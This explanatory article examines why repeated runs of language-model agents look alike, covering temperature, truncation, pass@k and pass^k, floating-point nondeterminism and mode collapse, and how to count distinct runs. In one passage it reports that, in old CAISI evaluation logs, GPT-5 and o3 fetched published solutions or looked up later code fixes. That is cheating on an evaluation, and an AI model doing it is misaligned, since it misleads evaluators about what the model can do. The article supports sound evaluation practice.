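# Why repeated runs of a language-model agent look alike, and how to count the distinct ones

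## What an agent run is and why evaluators repeat it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running code or searching the web, and uses the result of each action to decide what to do next. Evaluators often give an agent the same task many times because its behaviour varies between attempts. Companies do this before a release, government institutes to judge risks, and academics to compare systems. Many of the attempts are still nearly alike, with the agent opening the same files, trying the same method and reaching the same answer in slightly different words. An evaluator who runs a hundred such attempts may learn little more than from ten, depending on what the attempts are for.

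### From one token to a finished run

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", almost all the probability falls on "Paris", but after "First, let me" it is spread over "look", "check", "read" and many others. Software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens.

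An agent needs a second loop around this one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, and the model generates a response. That response is either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that requests an action, such as running a command to list the files in a folder. The program carries out the action, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

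The program around the model is the scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls it a "harness" and points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and scaffold together. The scaffold can greatly affect the score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested the model Devstral-2 on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source software. The model fixed 63.5% of them with one scaffold and 34.9% with another.

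A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the last action. Its trajectory is the record, in order, of the opening prompt, the model's responses and the environment's replies. (Other authors call the run a "trial" and the trajectory a "transcript" or "trace".) The model computes the probabilities for each new token from the text so far, so a small early difference can grow. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on a bug in Django, a web framework. The runs matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to search for a particular class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run went on to search a single file and patch the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and produced a working fix. Both runs used temperature 0, at which the software should always pick the most likely token, but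 rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can still change an occasional token.

Most such splits have no consequence of this kind. In the same experiments, runs of another model under its usual settings typically diverged at about the fifth token. Two runs can differ there and still do the same work, so "near-identical" cannot mean identical text.

### Three purposes of repetition

The most common reason to repeat a run is to estimate how often something happens, usually success. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends several trials per test item for this reason. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature on a full benchmark ten times each, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to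 6.0 percentage points, so an improvement of two or three points reported from a single pass through the benchmark may be due to chance. They calculated that reliably detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine passes per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36.

Other evaluators want to find behaviour that is possible but rare. An agent that wipes a database once in a thousand runs can still have an excellent average score. If a behaviour has probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred runs, twenty runs miss it 82% of the time, and an evaluator needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Rarer behaviours soon require an impractical number of runs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that measuring a one-in-100,000 event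 takes around a million samples, nearly all of them uninformative. Behaviours that rare still matter because deployed models answer billions of queries a day, while test sets hold only hundreds or thousands, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out.

In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, found rare behaviour of this sort in agents when it searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. On 40 hacking puzzles, it found three cases of GPT-5 fetching a published solution from the internet, one of o3 doing so, and none for the other models. On 498 software bugs, o3 twice looked up how later versions of the code had fixed the problem. Each model had attempted each bug only once, so finding no cheating by a model on these bugs is weak evidence that it wouldn't cheat on a second try.

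Finding rare cases can take far more repetition than estimating a frequency. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 5,694 safety-test prompts five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate experiment. The share of unsafe responses was nearly the same, 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five samples per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate but missed about half of the prompts that could produce an unsafe response. Some of the extra failures are probably grading mistakes, since the automatic grader agreed with a human on only 80% of a checked sample and had many more chances to err with 150 responses per prompt. The experiments also sampled single responses, not agent runs. Finding rare cases would still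 take more repetition after accounting for both limitations, because this follows from the arithmetic in the previous paragraphs.

The remaining purpose of repeating a run is to get at least one success. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate many candidate programs and keep one that passes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that the original Codex model solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Evaluators measure success over several attempts because users and attackers can also retry.

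Near-identical runs do the least harm to these purposes when the evaluator wants to estimate how often an agent does something on a particular task. If an agent takes the same approach in 95 runs out of 100, the evaluator wants to know that, and a more varied set of runs would misreport it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) count similarity between trajectories in an agent's favour, because auditors can more easily check a procedure that stays the same. They allow that open-ended creative work may call for varied trajectories instead.

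In a search for rare behaviour, each near-copy shows the common behaviour again and uses up a run that could have shown something else. For someone who needs only one success, a single run is enough if the common approach works, and the copies tend to fail together if it doesn't. Chen and colleagues found that one mid-sized model did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it generated a single sample and at 0.8 when it generated a hundred. They attributed this to the greater diversity of the samples at the higher temperature.

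### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures express the difference between needing one success and needing success every time. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because a company that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to work for every customer. For a task with n runs, of which c succeeded, the estimates are:

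pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and it equals zero when b is larger than a. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs on one task and k is 2, the ten runs form 45 pairs. Both runs failed in 21 pairs, both succeeded in 3, and one of the two succeeded in the other 21. So pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53, and pass^2 is 3/45, or about 0.07. With k = 1, both measures equal the success rate of 0.30.

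Skipping the counting and computing 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 for pass@k and 0.3² = 0.09 for pass^k makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high on average. Chen and colleagues show this bias for pass@k. The shortcut is equivalent to drawing the two runs with replacement, so the same run can be drawn twice, and the two outcomes then always match. The error is small here, but with k = 5 the same ten runs give a pass@k of 0.92 by the proper formula and 0.83 by the shortcut.

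The two measures can differ widely on real benchmarks. Bjarnason and colleagues report that the coding model DeepSWE-preview, with one of their scaffolds, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. In the retail half of τ-bench, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts and succeeded on all eight attempts about 25% of the time. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the model would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. The observed 25% is much higher because the model almost always succeeded on some tasks and seldom on others.

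Both measures record only whether a run succeeded. They don't show whether successful runs used different methods or whether failed runs made the same mistake. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* similarly argues that average pass rates, the form in which the institute most often reports its results, hide differences when used alone that a reader of the trajectories would notice.

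### Twenty runs of a data-analysis agent

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent a table of hospital records and asks whether a new drug shortened patients' stays. The evaluator runs the agent 20 times with the same prompt, data and settings, reads the trajectories and sorts them by approach.

| Approach | Runs |
|---|---|
| Regression of length of stay on the drug, adjusted for age and sex | 14 |
| Comparison of each treated patient with a similar untreated one | 3 |
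| Plain difference between the two groups' averages | 1 |
| Survival model, which treats discharge as an event in time | 1 |
| Regression after deleting the longest stays as outliers | 1 |

The evaluator can describe the sample size in two ways. The nominal sample count is twenty, the number of runs made, each started afresh with no access to the others. The number of approaches is five, but that count gives the plain comparison of averages, which appeared once, the same weight as the regression, which appeared fourteen times. A twenty-first run might also add a sixth approach.

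Someone who mainly wants to know whether the agent ever deletes inconvenient data has only one example in twenty runs. At the 95% confidence level, that is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one run in 800 to one in four. There is more evidence about how often the agent chooses the ordinary regression, which it used in fourteen runs and not in the other six. But the tally alone doesn't show whether those fourteen regressions should count as fourteen observations, one, or something in between.

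## What low temperature does to a single choice and to a whole run

The fourteen regressions in the hospital example may be partly due to the temperature at which the evaluator ran the agent. An agent makes many choices in a row, so a low temperature that has only a modest effect on each choice can make most runs follow the same path.

### One choice

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. Software divides these scores by the temperature T and converts them into probabilities. The result is the same as raising each of the model's original probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them so that they sum to 1:

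pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Here pᵢ is the original probability of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. As T falls towards 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

Suppose an agent chooses among three approaches with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1, and a single token determines the choice. At T = 0.3, each probability is raised to the power 1/T, or 3.33. This gives about 0.182, 0.018 and 0.0005, and dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.91, 0.09 and 0.002. The most likely approach is now almost 400 times as likely as the least likely, up from six times at T = 1.

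Temperature T raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 leaves that ratio unchanged. A ratio close to 1 hardly moves. If a model is split 51 to 49 between two synonyms, a temperature of 0.3 makes the split 53 to 47. Runs at a low temperature can therefore still differ in wording, where the options are often evenly matched, while nearly all of them follow the favoured approach.

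In the hospital example, suppose that the agent ran at T = 1, that it chose its approach with one token, and that its probabilities matched the tally: 0.70 for the adjusted regression, 0.15 for matching similar patients, and 0.05 for each of the other three approaches. By the same arithmetic, at T = 0.3 it would choose the regression 99.4% of the time, and all twenty runs in a set would choose it about 88% of the time. The probability of deleting the longest stays would fall from 1 in 20 to 1 in 6,700.

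### Several choices in a row

A run with five such choices, each among three options, can take 243 paths. If the choices are independent, the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. The most likely path has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, at T = 1 and about 0.62 at T = 0.3. The chance that two runs take exactly the same path rises from 2% to 40%.

| Temperature | Probabilities of the three options | Probability of the commonest path | Chance that a run includes the rarest option at least once |
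|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.69, 0.26, 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.91, 0.09, 0.002 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column matters most to someone looking for rare behaviour. The unlikely option appears at least once in about two runs in five at T = 1, but in about one in a hundred at T = 0.3.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit on how much of the set of valid outputs a model can effectively cover if it must almost never produce an invalid one. The proof assumes that the probabilities of the candidate tokens fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next, and that the valid tokens rank first. As the tolerance for invalid outputs shrinks towards zero, the maximum coverage approaches (1/2)^m, where m is the number of steps with more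 than one valid continuation. That is about 3% for five such steps and 0.1% for ten. Real token probabilities only roughly follow this pattern, but the result illustrates how quickly losses at individual steps accumulate over a run.

The five-choice calculation rests on two assumptions, and both fail in real runs.

The calculation above assumes that the choices are independent, but an earlier choice can change the later options. An agent that chooses a survival model, for example, then faces different options from one that chooses a regression. The probability of a path is still a product, but each factor is now the probability of a choice given everything before it. If the first choice settles the other four, the run contains only one real decision, and the most common path has a probability of 0.6 at T = 1 and 0.91 at T = 0.3. This kind of dependence makes runs more alike at both temperatures.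 With many independent choices, however, runs differ even at a low temperature: after fifty choices like the one above, the most common path has a probability of less than 1% at T = 0.3.

The similarity of long runs therefore depends on how many real decisions they contain, usually far fewer than the number of tokens. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe a solution to a mathematics problem as a few consequential choices, such as whether to use induction or contradiction, followed by many tokens that work out the consequences. They looked for these choices at points where the model's uncertainty about the next token had just jumped. For each of 500 competition problems, they generated one solution and picked the five points with the largest jumps and the five with the smallest. They kept the text up to each point and generated the rest again 16 times. On average,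 the 16 new endings gave about ten different answers when they started from a large jump, and between seven and eight when they started from a small one. The difference is modest partly because generating a new ending from any point also means making every later decision again.

The other assumption is that each approach corresponds to a single token, but a model can often express the same approach in several ways. Temperature acts on tokens, so a low temperature favours the most likely token, which may not belong to the most likely approach. Suppose the model could open the most common approach with any of six words, each with a probability of 0.1, while the other two approaches have one opening word each. At T = 1, the approaches still have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.3, the second approach gets 85% and the most common one only 13%, because each of its six words is less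 likely than the second approach's single word.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole sequences

Sampling at a low temperature also generally gives a different result from raising the probability of each complete sequence to a power α and rescaling once over all sequences, even when α = 1/T. The result of the second operation is called the power distribution. Karan and Du (2025), in an earlier paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, compare the two operations and call it a common misconception that a low temperature favours the most likely complete texts.

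Suppose a model's first token is either a, with probability 0.55, or b, with probability 0.45. After a, there are two equally likely continuations, so each complete sequence that starts with a has probability 0.275. After b, there is only one continuation, so that sequence has probability 0.45 and is the most likely of the three.

A temperature of T = 0.25 raises probabilities to the fourth power before rescaling them. In token-level sampling, the first token's probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 become 0.55⁴ and 0.45⁴, so `a` is chosen 69% of the time. Applying the same exponent to whole-sequence probabilities gives 0.0057 for each of the two sequences that start with `a` and 0.041 for the one that starts with `b`, so `b` has 78% after rescaling.

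The difference comes from the second step. After *a*, each of the two continuations has a probability of 0.5, and raising both to the fourth power leaves a total of only 0.125. Token-level sampling rescales this total to 1, so the uncertainty after *a* doesn't lower the probability of choosing *a*. The power distribution doesn't rescale at this step, so the factor of 0.125 stays in the result. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that the two methods agree only if the product of these step-by-step totals is the same for every sequence. Real models almost never meet this condition.

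The size of the disagreement between low-temperature sampling and the power distribution varies. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), 31% of answers at T = 0.5 begin with the token that leads to uncertain continuations, against 21% under the power distribution with the matching exponent. Zhou and colleagues proved that the two distributions can be almost disjoint even for sequences of two tokens. In their construction, one opening token has a single continuation and the other has many. If the token with a single continuation has a probability of 0.25, and the other has 0.75 spread evenly over 100 continuations, sampling at a temperature of 0.25 picks the single-continuation token about 1% of the time, while the power distribution picks it more than 99.9% of the time.

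Karan and Du were interested in the power distribution because it might improve answers. On the same 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a temperature of 0.25, and 74.8% with their approximate method for sampling from the power distribution. The reason for the last gain is in dispute. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that existing methods don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computing. One method keeps a pool of 64 candidate texts, but the final pool descended from only six beginnings. A much simpler procedure, which repeatedly keeps the candidates with the highest probability, reproduced most of the gains. When Talwar and colleagues trained a model to match the power distribution more closely, its advantage over a low temperature was noisy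 and appeared only for some models and tasks. These results cast doubt on the power distribution as a way to get better answers, but they don't affect the arithmetic that separates the two kinds of sharpening.

At a low temperature, an approach may disappear if it requires even one token that is unlikely at the point where it occurs, even if every token after it is likely. In the example with a and b, greedy decoding never produces the most likely complete sequence, because b is less likely at the first token. An approach with a likely opening can survive even when many continuations are about equally likely. Suppose an agent usually begins a data analysis by fitting a regression, and occasionally by loading a library for survival models. Lowering the temperature may remove the survival analysis completely, even if the agent would have carried it out the same way every time. The regressions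 will remain, and can still vary in details where the options are about equally likely.

An approach that shares a common opening with others and separates from them later loses probability at each unlikely step, so three mildly unusual steps can make it as rare as an approach with one very unusual step. In the running example, three choices that each have probability 0.3 at T = 1 have a joint probability of 0.027, which falls to about 0.0007 at T = 0.3.

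### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before they choose, which is called truncation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known forms. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. A newer rule, min-p, keeps every token whose probability is at least a certain fraction of the top token's. In each case the software rescales the remaining probabilities and samples from them.

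Sampling software often applies truncation after temperature, so lowering the temperature can make truncation drop more options. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a top-p setting of 0.95, all three approaches remain available at T = 1, because the first two add up to only 0.9. At T = 0.3 the first two add up to 0.998, and the software drops the third. With top-p at 0.9 and T = 0.3, the first approach passes the threshold alone, at 0.908. The agent then takes it every time, as it would at temperature 0, although neither setting looks extreme.

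Truncation can make a rare behaviour impossible to find, whereas low temperature alone only makes it rarer. At T = 0.3 the third approach has a probability of 0.002, so 1,300 runs give an evaluator about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If truncation removes the token for that approach, its probability at that point is zero, and no number of runs will produce it unless the agent can reach the same approach through other words or at a later step.

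Truncation removes the long tail of unlikely tokens, many of which are nonsense, but it is hard to know where to cut. Banayeeanzade and colleagues point out that top-k assumes a roughly fixed number of good options, top-p a fixed share of the probability, and min-p a fixed ratio to the top token. None of these assumptions holds from one step to the next. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name a random US state, the model ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones. A cutoff at the true number of valid tokens at each step gave outputs that were all valid and evenly spread, and the standard rules did worse because they missed that cutoff. In open-ended writing, the ranking mixes valid and invalid tokens, so any cutoff strict enough to exclude the invalid ones also discards valid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if this happens at m steps, the share of valid outputs that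 can still be generated shrinks exponentially in m.

Evaluators can't always choose these settings. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for that model. OpenRouter ignores the settings if a user includes them for these models, so someone who requests temperature 0 gets whatever sampling the provider uses, and a report that lists "temperature 0" would be wrong.

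### Why temperature 0 still doesn't give identical text

Even where greedy decoding is available, rounding can make two runs differ, as it did from the 94th token onward in the pair on the Django bug.

Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of an addition can depend on the order of its terms. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. Starting from 1 and adding them one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is too small to change it. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for each token.

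Something must also change the order between runs. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies varying server load as the main reason. Horace He and others published the post in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size changes with the number of other requests, so the same prompt can produce different text on a quiet server and on a busy one. The post argues that this, and not the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor finishes simultaneous calculations, is the main cause, although the latter is a popular explanation.

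In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) tested whether batching changes the most likely token in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They processed the same text sequences twice alone and once in batches of 32. The two solo passes agreed at all 32,640 steps. Batching changed the most likely token at 62 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps that were near-ties, where the top two logits differed by less than 0.05, so the leading token was at most about 5% more likely than the runner-up.

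A rate of 0.19% is small for one token, but it compounds over a run, as deliberate choices do. If the changes were independent, a text of 1,000 tokens would have about an 85% chance of at least one. Long outputs are affected more because they have more tokens that can change and more text after a change in which the two versions can drift apart. Yuan and colleagues ran four models greedily on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On a competition-mathematics test, the standard deviation of accuracy across the combinations was about 9 percentage points for one model that writes long chains of reasoning and below 2 points for the two models that write shorter answers.

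More precise arithmetic nearly removes the problem. In another test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batching changed 320 of 32,640 steps in BF16, 45 in FP16 (a more precise 16-bit format), and none in the 32-bit format FP32. FP32 needs roughly twice the memory and computation. Thinking Machines instead released replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and Willison reports that Qwen3-8B ran deterministically with them. Such routines also slow the system down. Anyone who rents a model over the internet still can't control other sources of variation. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the software routine for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, and got different text for 39% to 55% of prompts. A provider can also update a model without changing its name. An agent's tools add further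 variation, since a web search or a file listing may return something new each time.

### Numerical noise is not a sample of the agent's behaviour

Joshi and colleagues distinguish randomness that people put into a system on purpose from variation that its hardware and software add by accident. Accidental variation doesn't follow the model's probabilities, so an evaluator can't treat twenty slightly different runs at temperature 0 as twenty draws from the agent's possible behaviour.

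With deliberate sampling at T = 1, an approach with a probability of 0.3 appears in about 30% of runs, so its frequency estimates the probability the model gives it. In greedy runs, rounding can change the outcome only where two options are almost tied. Options with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 differ by 0.69 in logits, while 99.9% of the disturbances that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured in BF16 were smaller than 0.38, so rounding at that token will almost never turn the first approach into the second. The second can still appear if an earlier near-tie goes the other way and changes the text leading up to the choice, but how often this happens depends on incidental wording and server traffic. The option at 0.3 may never appear in a thousand greedy runs, even though an option almost tied for first may appear in half of them.

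The accidental part of the variation isn't random in the usual sense. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave the same pattern of disturbances, which suggests that the software added numbers in the same order for all three. They also found that, with BF16, batching made no difference for sequences of 512 tokens but disturbed more than half of the steps for sequences of 256 tokens. Whether an evaluator sees any variation at temperature 0 can therefore depend on prompt length.

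Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, makes the deliberate part of the sampling repeatable, but rounding can still alter the probabilities to which the software applies its random numbers. Joshi and colleagues argue that evaluators should care less about identical text than about whether the frequencies of different outcomes stay the same when someone repeats the experiment. They also argue that tests at temperature 0 understate risk, because some dangerous outputs appear only when evaluators sample many times. The calculations above support this point, since an unlikely first token that leads to a harmful approach has zero probability under greedy decoding, except in the few cases where rounding changes the text before it.

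## Why raising the temperature often fails to restore variety

Raising the temperature makes unlikely approaches more probable, but how well this restores variety depends on the probabilities the model starts with. Most agents run on models that developers have trained further to follow instructions, and this training moves probability onto a few typical answers. The answers of such a model already vary little at T = 1, and a higher temperature adds probability to nonsense as well as to the neglected approaches. Some current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, no longer accept a temperature setting, so evaluators can't try raising it.

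### Mode collapse

In mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers even though many others would be valid. A "mode" is a peak of a probability distribution. The term "mode collapse" comes from research on image generators that kept producing the same few kinds of picture. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to train models for variety, describes mode collapse as common to post-trained language models.

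The term "mode collapse" became common for language models after November 2022, when the pseudonymous researcher janus published "Mysteries of mode collapse" on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same noncommittal reply each time janus asked it whether bugs are real. Janus first attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. After learning that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF for this model, janus changed the post's title and added a correction. OpenAI had instead trained the model to imitate human-written demonstrations and model outputs that people had rated highly. In March 2023, Arthur Conmy and Beren Millidge disputed more generally that RLHF was the special cause, in a post titled "RLHF does not appear to differentially cause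 mode-collapse".

These posts relied on small experiments with models that are now obsolete, but later measurements support the broader view that several kinds of training can make a model's outputs less varied.

### How training concentrates probability

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They then post-train it, usually with one or more of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

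Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. If every prompt comes with one answer, training raises the probability of that answer and lowers the probability of all others, including equally good ones. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) tested this on tic-tac-toe and three variants, where a computer can work out the best moves. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on positions paired with a single best move, and separately on the same pool of positions paired with every best move. When trained on single moves and allowed to reason before moving, the model became almost deterministic, even in positions with several equally good moves. Training on every best move kept much more variety at similar accuracy on the positions used in training.

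Better players have fewer good moves to choose from, so some loss of variety is unavoidable. Sha and colleagues therefore calculated the greatest variety that a player with a given accuracy could have. The models trained on single moves fell well below this maximum, and most of the drop happened in the first few passes through the training data, before the models had become accurate.

Preference training uses pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. In RLHF, the developer fits a reward function r to these preferences, then trains the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. A constant β sets the penalty for moving away. The ideal result of this training gives answer y the probability

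p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where p₀ is the model's distribution before the training and ∝ means "proportional to". A small difference in reward can have a large effect. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, one earns 0.2 more reward than the other, and β is 0.05. The better-rewarded answer becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the other, and the split changes from 50:50 to 98:2.

Even answers of equal merit can drift apart in this way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who compare answers systematically favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. Suppose the reward is an answer's merit plus α times the logarithm of p₀(y), so that answers the model already found likely earn a bonus. For answers of equal merit, the formula above then becomes

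p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

This is the power distribution from the previous section. If three equally good approaches start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 2.33 times β, the exponent is 3.33 and the new probabilities are 0.91, 0.09 and 0.002. Sampling the original model at a temperature of 0.3 would have produced the same probabilities, but the trained model has them at T = 1. For a single choice, setting T to 3.33 would undo the change exactly. For answers of many tokens it generally wouldn't, because training sharpened the distribution over whole answers.

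Zhang and colleagues confirmed the bias in preference datasets and consider it a central cause of mode collapse. It can't be the only cause, because some models lose most of their variety before any preference training.

The clearest evidence for this comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 of these copies on 15 tasks, from summaries and mathematics to stories. They generated 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and their fine-tuning data came from only two other models. The Instruct models answer directly, and their fine-tuning data came from a wider range of sources. The developers made the RL-Zero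 models by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without the other stages.

| Version | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change in preference training | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The numbers are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks. Think and Instruct end up about equally narrow, but their variety changes differently during training. The developers started the Instruct fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model, so the 38% loss in the second row includes a partial recovery from the 62% loss in the first. Broader data may have caused that recovery, but retraining a model that has already lost variety may also affect it differently from training a fresh one.

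Reinforcement learning reduced variety only a little on average, but much more on some tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced the Instruct model's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. The reward there depends only on whether the answer is correct, so a correct method that the model already uses often is rewarded often, and each reward makes the method more common.

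The outputs became more alike in meaning while their wording stayed varied. On story writing, a measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An evaluator who compares runs word by word could miss this loss of variety.

Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers, which can differ in more ways than right ones. The base model solved 56% of the school problems on a single attempt, while the Think model solved 93%. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct outputs alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained, so most of it was a real narrowing among correct answers. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained.

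### What a higher temperature does to a narrowed model

Sha and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether raising the temperature restores variety. They had two versions of Qwen3-8B play at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3, without written reasoning. One was the released model, which had already gone through general post-training, and the other had been fine-tuned on single best moves. They measured variety as entropy, which is zero when the model always does the same thing.

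| Step in temperature | Gain in entropy, released model | Gain in entropy, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.727 | 0.088 |
| 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.481 | 0.059 |

Over the whole range, the released model gained about eight times as much as the fine-tuned one. Its gain is equivalent to having at least 2.3 times as many equally likely options, compared with at most 1.16 times for the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model's second gain is small enough to be due to chance.

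Sampling at temperature T raises the ratio between two moves' probabilities to the power 1/T, so a small increase in temperature leaves a very strong preference mostly intact. If a model prefers one move to another by 6 to 1 at temperature 1, a temperature of 1.3 reduces the ratio to about 4 to 1. If fine-tuning has raised the ratio to 10,000 to 1, the same temperature only reduces it to about 1,200 to 1. Reducing it to 10 to 1 would take a temperature of 4.

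The released model in this experiment responded well to a higher temperature, so post-training doesn't always make temperature useless. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, found something similar in sixteen models on school science and mathematics questions. They interrupted each model's reasoning at intervals and generated 16 continuations from each point to see which final answers were still possible. Instruction tuning reduced the number of possible answers, and a higher temperature increased it. Raising the temperature fails when training has made the preference very strong, or when the temperature has to be so high that the output becomes mostly nonsense.

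At high enough temperatures, a model mostly samples nonsense because its vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens or more, and at most points nearly all of them would be wrong. For example, an agent's next token might begin one of three sensible approaches with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009, while 10,000 useless tokens share the remaining 0.001.

| Temperature | Common approach | Second approach | Third approach | Any useless token |
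|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

The third approach becomes slightly more likely at T = 1.5 but less likely again at T = 2, when most of the probability goes to useless tokens. Truncation would remove many of those tokens, but it would also remove the third approach if useless tokens ranked above it.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues separate these two problems. A model has good order calibration if it ranks every valid token above every invalid one. It has good shape calibration if it gives each valid token a probability in proportion to the number of valid texts that begin with it. Across 14 models, they found failures of both kinds. A typical distribution has a few very likely tokens, followed by a long tail in which valid and invalid tokens are mixed.

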